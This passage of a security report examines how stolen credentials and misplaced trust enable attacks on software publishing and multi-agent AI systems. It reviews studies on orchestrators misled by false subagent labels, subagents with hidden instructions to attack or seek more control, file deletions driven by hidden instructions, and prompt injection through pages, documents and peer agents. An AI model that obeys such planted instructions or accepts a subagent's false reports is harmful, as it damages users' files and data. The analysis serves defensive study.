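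In scenarios where someone impersonated a trusted party, the over-exposure rate was 20%, compared with 41% for requests that were urgent or outside the agent's usual remit. Xu and colleagues think obvious signs of malice gave the impersonators away. If so, these agents were more at risk when cooperating with a partner under pressure than when facing a crude impostor. No agent in the study had to prove its identity, so the results give little evidence about what verification would add.

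### Labels that decide who gets the work

In larger systems, one agent, called the orchestrator, often hands tasks to subagents and decides which of their answers to act on. It usually sees a short description of each subagent, such as the name of the AI model that runs it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions affect the orchestrator's choices.

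The experiment used 1,890 tasks built from 30 risky situations, such as a web page with hidden instructions or an add-on that secretly sends files elsewhere. Each task had four subagents. One had private instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change any files itself, so harm could happen only through a subagent it had given work to. Eight models served as orchestrator, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the newest models in any of these experiments. They ran under three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and subagents, and produced 27,826 usable runs.

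The labels were true in some runs and hidden in others. In the remaining runs, the researchers swapped two subagents' model names, reversed the labels marking models as top-tier or cheaper, or reversed the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family.

In one run, a user asked the orchestrator, GLM-5.2, to free disk space with a cleaning tool that deletes far more than it should. Subagent A was from the same model family as the orchestrator but was labelled an outsider, and subagent B was an outsider labelled as family. The orchestrator let A only inspect the tool and had B delete the files. A third subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the tool stayed installed. Labelling A correctly might not have protected the user, though, because A had read the script and recommended the clean-up without objecting.

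Across the eight systems that ran under OpenCode, one of the harnesses, false labels tended to favour the risky subagent. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which it received work from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which its answer determined what the system did from 18.1% to 25.3%. Swapping model names raised the share in which it received work from 64.2% to 79.1%, and the share in which the orchestrator adopted its answer from 56.2% to 70.8%. Reversing the tier labels had a smaller effect on which subagent received work, but it raised the share of tasks in which the risky subagent was consulted first from 12.3% to 33.9%.

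The paper's headline result is a larger reported effect, in which reversing the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky answer, from 25.9% of tasks under true labels to 74.6%. The 25.9% is hard to reconcile with the risky subagent receiving work in 62.3% of tasks under true labels, unless the two figures cover different sets of tasks. The figures for later stages are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

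Even those results may overstate the effect. Mao and colleagues say that a task can change a label while the model behind it stays the same, but in the examples they print, the set of subagents changes too. In one pair of examples, the risky subagent is D, the last of four, when the labels are true, and A, the first, when they are swapped. If orchestrators tend to start with A, they would consult a risky A more often whatever its label. A better comparison would keep the models and their order fixed and change only the labels. Another AI model scored the runs, but this is less of a concern because its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

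The paper's other main finding is that orchestrators acted on the risky answer in 72.0% of cases where evidence from another subagent contradicted it. This figure reflects more than trust in identity, because it includes runs in which the researchers had hidden every label. In one of those runs, a subagent followed hidden instructions and deleted a file, a second subagent assigned to check its work did the same, and the orchestrator accepted both reports. An orchestrator can evidently keep relying on a bad source even without any information about its identity.

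Newer and stronger models did not reliably do better on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on the contradicted answer in 48.6% of cases under OpenCode, the lowest rate in that harness, but Kimi K3 did so in 92.0%. MiniMax-M3 did so in 77.7%, slightly more often than the earlier MiniMax-M2.5 at 76.0%. But the stronger model in each family left less harm behind. For example, on a 0 to 100 scale of final harm, GLM-5.2 scored 17.9 and the older GLM-4.7 scored 34.3.

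### Checking that the labels are true

Mao and colleagues tried verifying subagents' labels to keep false ones from misleading the orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Before any work began, their software compared each subagent's configured model with a trusted list and rejected any mismatch. It then notified the orchestrator that the identities were genuine.

Verification did not reduce the final harm. The table shows the harm scores for this remedy and two others, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

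| Harness | No remedy | Labels verified | Labels hidden | Check required before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to verification leaving the label in place and making it more believable. That fits the set-up. The check established which model a subagent ran on, but the danger came from private instructions that one subagent had received. That subagent's label was true but did not reveal those instructions.

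The evidence for the explanation is still thin. Only the OpenCode increase, 6.5 points, is large. The increase under OpenClaw was 0.2 points. Hiding the labels should have lowered harm, but it raised harm by 0.5 points under OpenCode and 1.5 under Pi, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Under Pi, verification even improved several other scores, including how often the orchestrator missed the risk. The test does show that verifying true facts about a subagent gave no protection when the subagent had bad instructions.

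The verification was also weak, since it checked a configuration and did not involve signatures. None of the three large experiments gave agents cryptographically verified identities. Lupinacci and colleagues connected one agent to another, and Xu and colleagues chose the trust score themselves. This evidence doesn't show how an agent reacts to a valid signature, or whether it then checks the content less carefully.

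Whether verification helps on balance also depends on who is attacking. Let x be the share of hostile requests that come from impostors, with the rest coming from genuine parties that an attacker controls. Let r be the chance that an agent obeys a hostile request under a trusted name when it can't verify anyone, and r + b the chance once it has verified the sender. If verification stops every impostor, the share of hostile requests that succeed changes from r to (1 − x)(r + b). Verification therefore helps as long as

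b < r·x / (1 − x)

Suppose r is 40%. If half of the hostile requests come from impostors, verification helps unless it makes the agent obey more than 80% of the remaining attackers. If only one in ten does, a rise to about 44% would cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and the share of impostors would not stay fixed, because some of those whom verification stops would try to steal a credential or steer a genuine agent instead. That is usually harder than typing a false name, so verification could still be worthwhile. But an agent that assumes verified senders are safe could lose much of the benefit.

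### What the tested remedies achieved

Hiding labels was the most consistent remedy in Mao and colleagues' test. It improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, and the score for missing a security risk fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points. But it barely changed the final harm, and it raised the average task time under OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds. Hiding labels also removes information that an orchestrator might need, such as which subagent runs a model strong enough for a difficult job.

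Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four subagents, instead of letting it choose how many to ask, cut the share of cases in which it adopted an unsafe claim from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread through the work fell by only about five points. The extra answers brought more support for the risky answer as well as more objections to it. With all four consulted, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one subagent recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

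The timing of corrections made a larger difference. When all four subagents had answered and one contradicted the risky answer, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so later. The comparison is between runs that happened to differ in timing, so easier cases may account for part of the gap.

The remedy closest to a compulsory check required subagents to gather fresh evidence before each change to the files. Under OpenCode, the score for missing a risk fell from 24.9 to 13.4, but tasks took more than twice as long. Under OpenClaw, it rose from 25.7 to 32.0, and five other scores also got worse. OpenClaw often failed to return subagents' answers, so the check often could not help, and a safer answer reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of OpenClaw's tasks.

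Xu and colleagues tested two ways of limiting leaks between agents. One splits a secret among several agents, so that reconstructing it requires enough of the pieces. The other adds a guardian agent that reviews a reply before it goes out. The table gives the over-exposure rates at low, medium and high trust, and their average.

| Model | Remedy | Low | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
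| DeepSeek | None | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek | Split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | Guardian agent | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | Guardian agent | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that splitting secrets cut authorization drift by 79.5% for DeepSeek and 88.4% for Llama-3-8B, more than the guardian did. Part of that reduction came from a higher leak rate at low trust, which they attribute to harmless extra messages that their strict measure counts as leaks. The guardian had a slightly lower average leak rate with both models. At high trust, agents still revealed too much in more than a third of conversations under either remedy.

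These remedies all act on a system's structure, whereas A-Trust, a method from June 2025, gives each message a trust score. This is sensible because a genuine agent can send nine honest messages and then a tenth that an outsider has shaped. Scoring each message at least gives the receiving agent a chance to reject the tenth, which would benefit from the sender's good record if the score applied to the sender instead.

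Restricting tools had the clearest effect in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, but only on the peer route. They replaced the command line with a tool for a single network test and tried GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the models ran the malicious command when a peer passed it on, because the receiving agent took from the message only the address that the tool needed. Attacks through the direct and document routes still succeeded on all three models. When the agents were given a tool with broader options, the peer route also worked again on all three.

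## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Companies can limit the damage from stolen credentials by making a valid credential less useful to the wrong holder. They can make it harder to copy, shorten how long it lasts, narrow what it permits, require another decision before an action goes ahead, or inspect the action no matter who requested it. Restricting an agent's tools can similarly limit the harm from a malicious message, even if the agent still trusts it.

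### Making credentials harder to copy

A publisher can generate its signing key inside a hardware device, such as a USB token or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant computer for storing keys). The publisher's software sends the device a file's digest and gets back a signature. The key never leaves the device, so an intruder can't copy and publish it the way Lapsus$ did with NVIDIA's keys.

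However, the device will sign any digest that the connected computer sends, so an intruder who controls that computer can get malware signed while they have access. Zhao and colleagues count both copying a publisher's key and gaining access to its signing machine as key theft. Hardware also complicates automated releases, because a cloud build service has nowhere to plug in a USB token. The publisher can rent a module that accepts signing requests over the network, but must then protect the login to that service.

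Proof of possession gives tokens similar protection. The service ties each token to a key that the application holds, and whoever presents the token must also use the key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a version for OAuth, also known as RFC 9449. Suppose the sales manager's chat tool uses it to read one customer record:

1. The chat tool generates a key pair. When it asks the login server for an access token, it attaches a proof, which is a short message that contains its public key and carries a signature made with the private one.
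2. The login server issues an access token that works only with that key.
3. To request the record, the chat tool writes a new proof. This one contains the type of request, the record's address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The tool signs the proof and sends it with the token.
4. The database service checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches both the request and the token.
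5. If any check fails, the service refuses the request.

A thief who has only the token fails at step 4 because he can't sign a proof. If he copies a whole request and its proof, he can at most repeat that request for a short time, and a service that records the identifiers will reject the repeat. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so in a payment order, for example, the encrypted connection would have to protect the payee and the amount.

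These measures don't stop an attacker who works from inside the legitimate machine. Fett and colleagues describe a malicious script running in a web application. Even if the browser refuses to export the private key, the script can use the browser to sign with it, as the genuine application does, and the resulting proof is valid. The script can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker along with the token. A service can block those by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just issued, but the script can still act while the application is open. Fett and colleagues think there is probably no feasible defence at this level except keeping the script out. The TanStack attacker was in a similar position, with code running inside the release job.

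An alternative standard, RFC 8705, ties tokens to a certificate that the application presents when it opens an encrypted connection. That suits programs on servers, but Fett and colleagues say it works poorly for people using browsers. Device-bound sessions apply the same idea to website logins. The browser keeps a key in the computer's security chip and must use it regularly to renew a short-lived session, so a copied session token soon stops working on another machine. Device-bound sessions would probably do less against the relays Huntress described, because the attacker's relay completes the login and the website might tie the session to the attacker's key.

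### Making credentials expire sooner or permit less

Since 1 March 2026, certificate authorities have had to limit the validity of new code-signing certificates to 460 days, down from 39 months. Two Microsoft employees proposed the change in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), and no member voted against it. The certificate authority SSL.com argues in *Reminder* that shorter validity periods give attackers less time to exploit a compromised certificate.

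The size of the benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the theft. Suppose a thief copies a key at a random point in its certificate's life of L days, and the CA revokes the certificate D days after the theft. The thief can sign malware until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it, whichever comes first. If D is no greater than L, he has on average

D − D²/(2L)

days. If nobody ever revokes the certificate, he has L/2. A plausible value for D is 237 days. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, and CAs in an earlier study took another 171 days on average to revoke a certificate after the first detection.

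| Certificate life | Average time to sign if nobody revokes | If the CA revokes after 237 days | If the CA revokes after 237 days but the thief can renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 months (about 1,187 days) | 594 days | 213 days | 237 days |
| 460 days | 230 days | 176 days | 237 days |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 237 days |

The new limit cuts the time in which a thief can sign with a stolen certificate by 61% if nobody revokes it, but by less than a fifth if the CA takes 237 days to revoke it. A three-day certificate cuts that time far more in both cases, but signatures on malware that the thief has already signed and timestamped stay valid after the certificate expires.

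The last column shows how renewal can undo the benefit. Some publishers keep the same key pair when they renew, and Zhao and colleagues found 56 public keys that holders had reused this way. The publisher ships the new certificate with every program, so a thief who has the old key can take the certificate from a download and keep signing. A thief who controls the account or machine that requests certificates can request the next certificate.

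Shorter credential lifetimes make automatic renewal more common. Coclin (2025), in *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change*, a post for the certificate authority DigiCert, presents the new limit as part of an effort to encourage automation. Automation saves work, but it also removes a chance for a person to notice a problem. To keep the benefit of a short lifetime, the system has to generate a new key at each renewal and require something the thief doesn't have.

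Tokens have the same weakness. Drift's access tokens expired quickly, but its refresh tokens could replace them. The Red Hat attacker got a new OIDC token each time he started a fake workflow.

Giving a credential a narrow scope limits the damage however long a thief holds it, but someone has to predict what its owner will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that try to do this automatically. One picks the permissions that an agent's proposed plan requires. Another issues tokens that an agent can narrow before passing them on but cannot widen, which is one of the mechanisms South found missing in chains of agents. The initial scope may still depend on an AI model, which can choose badly.

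Several narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one, as when three helper agents each received a copy of the same £20,000 limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

Maintainers can limit release rights in a similar way. They can specify which branches may publish in a GitHub environment, then enter the environment's name in npm's trusted publishing settings. npm checks the name, and GitHub enforces the branch rule. BoostSecurity calls this the one control that ties publication to a trusted branch, but warns that it does less for a project with a single maintainer. Such a project has no second person to review changes, so a thief with the maintainer's credential can alter the protected branch too.

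Maintainers can also give only the publishing job permission to request an OIDC token. If TanStack had run its tests in a job without that permission, the failed tests would probably have kept the publishing job from starting. But the altered cache could still have reached the publishing job in a later release whose tests passed.

### Requiring a second decision

Staged publishing separates uploading a package from releasing it. npm made it available in May 2026, shortly after the TanStack attack. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an uploaded package waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Maintainers can restrict a trusted workflow to staging, so that npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases.

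How well staged publishing protects a package depends on the package's settings. GitHub now lets a package have several trusted publishing configurations, and npm accepts a release that matches any one of them, so a single configuration that allows direct publishing lets an attacker bypass the stricter ones. Staged publishing also wouldn't have stopped the axios attacker if he could get past the account's second factor again, because he could have approved his own package.

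Maintainers may also approve a release carelessly. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a page where they can download and inspect the waiting files, but they can also approve up to 100 package versions there with one second-factor check. Each batch can include only one version of any package, so a maintainer who was expecting a release could have approved TanStack's 84 malicious versions of 42 packages with two checks, one for each batch.

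Approving each consequential action works better if the approval covers that exact action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the company ChainIT's design for doing this with payments. The software computes a hash of the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details, and a person approves that hash. If anyone then changes the account number, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. The design also reserves money from the budget before authorising a payment, so two simultaneous requests can't spend the same money. That would prevent the problem with the three helper agents. The paper doesn't report any tests of the design.

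In this design, an agent can pay on its own within the authority a person gave it, but a new payee, a changed account or a higher amount requires a person's approval. The furniture maker's agent would have had to ask the finance manager before paying £3,840 into the outsider's account. She might still have approved it because of the invoice's claim that the timber merchant had changed banks. To catch the fraud, she would have had to call the merchant on a number she already had. The two payments of £4,600 would have gone through unless the company had a rule about splitting invoices.

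Approvals can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang describe an approved message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws permission. A system that checks only at approval would still send it. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that services should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

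A broker is a separate program that holds the credential and carries out requests for the agent. The agent never sees the secret, so a poisoned document can't make the agent reveal it. In one system that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and the broker uses the credential only for that operation. Without such a rule, a broker would carry out any request the agent had permission to make, including one an outsider had planted. A broker would also hold many credentials in one place. LiteLLM's software acts as a broker for companies that use several AI models, and the malware in its hijacked release searched for the credentials that the software stored.

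### Checks that ignore identity

Some checks treat a famous publisher's package the same as a stranger's. npm now scans every package for malware before making it available, and GitHub's September 2026 update disables the approval button until the scan finishes. A scan can miss new malware, but if it doesn't depend on who sent the file, a stolen credential gives an attacker no advantage in passing it.

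A useful safeguard for AI agents is to restrict where sensitive values can come from. Zhou and Zhang describe a system whose rules list the permitted sources. The furniture maker could allow its agent to take invoice amounts from emails but account numbers only from the company's own list of suppliers. Even if the agent tried to follow the outsider's instructions, it could not pay the wrong account. Somebody has to keep the list accurate, and an attacker who can edit it can get round the rule.

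Programmers can also wait before installing a new release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day after each release before installing it would have avoided 36 of them, and waiting a week would have avoided 40.

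These results come from attacks that were discovered, most of them quickly. A week's wait would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months. An attacker who expects people to wait can also delay the harmful behaviour. Waiting works partly because security companies inspect new packages in the meantime, but it also delays urgent fixes. The package manager pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default since version 11, but unless the user explicitly sets a wait, it will install a newer release if no older one fits.

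Another check is to rebuild a package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. SLSA points out that an independent rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have used the altered cache, so its output would have differed from the malicious version. Users can also install the independently built copy.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if the two files were identical or differed only in things that don't affect how the program runs, such as dates and documentation. The table gives their results for packages published without provenance. The last column is the product of the other two.

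| Registry | Rebuild finished | Matches among finished rebuilds | Matches among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |

The most common obstacle was finding the right commit. Crates.io did best because its packages carry information about the source they came from. When a finished rebuild didn't match exactly, the cause was usually not malicious. One Python package differed because its maintainers had used version 3.2.3 of a build tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6. Changed tool versions, files generated by the release workflow, and edits the workflow made to the source accounted for 61% of the differences the researchers traced.

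Nearly half of the finished npm rebuilds did not match, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. A mismatch is more suspicious if every earlier version of the package matched. Rebuilding also can't reveal malicious code already in the source, and a rebuild from a commit the attacker supplied may reproduce the malware.

### Noticing abuse and ending it

Alerts on unusual behaviour catch attackers who use valid credentials. The State Department discovered Storm-0558 that way, and Drift's customers could have looked for logins from Tor addresses. But such alerts also produce false alarms, which make companies reluctant to let software act on its own. Waiting for a person to approve the software's response, as Darktrace's customer required, is riskier when the attacker is a fast AI agent.

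A transparency log is a public record that lets anyone check which signatures or certificates exist. PyPI (2024) publishes attestations to such a log partly so that an attacker who takes over a project, or PyPI itself, can't publish under its name without leaving a trace. The trace is useful only if someone looks, and nobody checked the log for Red Hat's throwaway branches in time.

CAs log website certificates publicly, but Windows code signing has no equivalent, and Zhao and colleagues recommend creating one. A publisher could then check the log for certificates that a CA had issued to an impostor in the publisher's name. The log would also have to record signatures for the publisher to detect a thief using its genuine certificate. This could matter a great deal, since most owners of stolen certificates appear not to notice the theft.

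Revoking a credential stops its use but doesn't undo what the attacker gained with it. BoostSecurity saw Red Hat's compromised account still taking actions at 20:24 UTC, hours after public reports of the attack. Its researchers suggested that the attacker might have held several secrets and switched between them, or still controlled the maintainer's computer and captured each new one. They had no evidence for either explanation. In both cases, revoking one credential would not have been enough. Defenders have to find every credential the attacker could have copied or created, and clean any infected computer before issuing new ones.

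### The burden on honest users

Critics reasonably object that these controls make volunteers do extra work because of a problem attackers cause. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm's move away from its older long-lived tokens disrupted maintainers' work. A project with one maintainer can't require a second person to approve its releases, and strict tools may reject an urgent fix that a maintainer publishes by hand.

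An optional setting in pnpm refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one, because the weaker evidence may mean that someone published the release with a stolen credential. Santos-Grueiro found that with this setting on, pnpm 10 couldn't install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was one genuine security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package. A maintainer had published it by hand for people using an older series, without the provenance that the newer series had.

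The setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstruction, including both malicious versions of axios. It caught axios 0.30.4 because it compares each release with all earlier ones, even those in a newer series, but for the same reason it also rejected the maintainers' own 0.30.3. Comparing releases only within their series would let semver's fix through, but also the attacker's axios 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found no version of the rule that could separate a recent manual fix from an attack. The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence.

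False alarms can weaken the protection because people respond to them by making exceptions. Of the 4,516 public GitHub projects that had turned the setting on, 37.1% exempted some releases, and 290 exempted whole packages. A project that exempted all of axios to allow version 0.30.3 would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4.

The objection is weaker for controls that need little effort, and those are the ones that have spread. PyPI's trusted publishing removed the need to store and change tokens. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped to build it, credited its ease of use for more than 19,000 projects signing up by November 2024. About a year later, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects and said that trusted publishers had made over 20% of that year's uploads. More than 52% of active users also had a second factor that resists phishing. According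 to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically, with no keys to manage.

Adoption is still low across whole registries. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro counted only npm packages that release regularly and found provenance for 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. BoostSecurity expects only a small fraction of maintainers to turn on staged publishing, since it is optional.

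Shorter-lived certificates cost publishers little extra money. Zhao and colleagues quote DigiCert's prices as $539 for one year and $1,536 for three, so three one-year certificates cost $81 more than one three-year certificate. The extra work of renewal probably matters more. Shorter lifetimes also do little to hinder criminals who buy certificates in false names, since 84% of the certificates they obtained that way already lasted only a year, compared with 29% of certificates used on harmless software.

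This suggests that registries and platforms should do the work where possible. When GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing a shared cache, it protected maintainers who didn't know about the risk. Waiting a day before installing a release requires no work from the maintainer. Approval steps take more effort, so they make most sense for widely used packages and large payments.

### Six cases against the controls

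In the table, "stopped" means the control would have prevented the attack as it happened. The attackers might still have found another way in, as Storm-0558 did when it turned to phishing. Where a cell names an investigator or analyst, the judgement is theirs. The rest are inferences from the published facts, and the invoice case is invented. BoostSecurity inferred Red Hat's settings from outside, and SLSA's analysis of TanStack is not TanStack's own postmortem.

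| Case | Harder to copy | Shorter or narrower | Second decision | Checks that ignore identity | Logs and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Stopped: Lapsus$ could not have leaked keys held in hardware | Irrelevant: the certificates had expired, and Windows still accepted them for drivers | Irrelevant: outsiders signed malware on their own computers | Limited: antivirus products could recognise the malware by its content | Limited: prompt revocation could have come before some of the malware |
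| TanStack | Irrelevant: the attacker's code could have used any key available to the job | Limited: a separate publishing job would probably not have run after the failed tests | Stopped, unless a maintainer had approved the packages | Limited: SLSA says that an alert on failed runs could have saved hours | Irrelevant: the log entries looked normal, and no long-lived credential needed revoking |
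| Red Hat | Limited: a key tied to the maintainer's computer would block use elsewhere, but not malware on it | Stopped: BoostSecurity says that a branch rule would have ruled out the throwaway branches | Stopped, according to BoostSecurity, by staged publishing | Limited: users who waited a day would have avoided packages that npm removed | Limited: the log named the throwaway branches, so a monitor could have raised an alarm |
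| Salesloft Drift | Limited: tokens alone would have failed, but the intruder might have reached the keys too | Limited: narrower scopes would have exposed fewer records | Limited: approval for large exports would have left small ones open | Limited: customers could have blocked logins from Tor | Limited: earlier revocation would have cut the exports short |
| Storm-0558 | Stopped, if hardware had always held the key | Stopped, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys | Irrelevant: reading email needs no approval | Limited: the State Department's alert exposed the intrusion | Limited: withdrawing the key ended the forgeries, but only after weeks of access |
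| Invoice-paying agent | Irrelevant: the agent signed with its own key | Limited: the weekly cap holds losses to £20,000 | Stopped, if the manager had called the merchant | Stopped: the new account was not on the supplier list | Irrelevant: a replacement key would go to the same agent |
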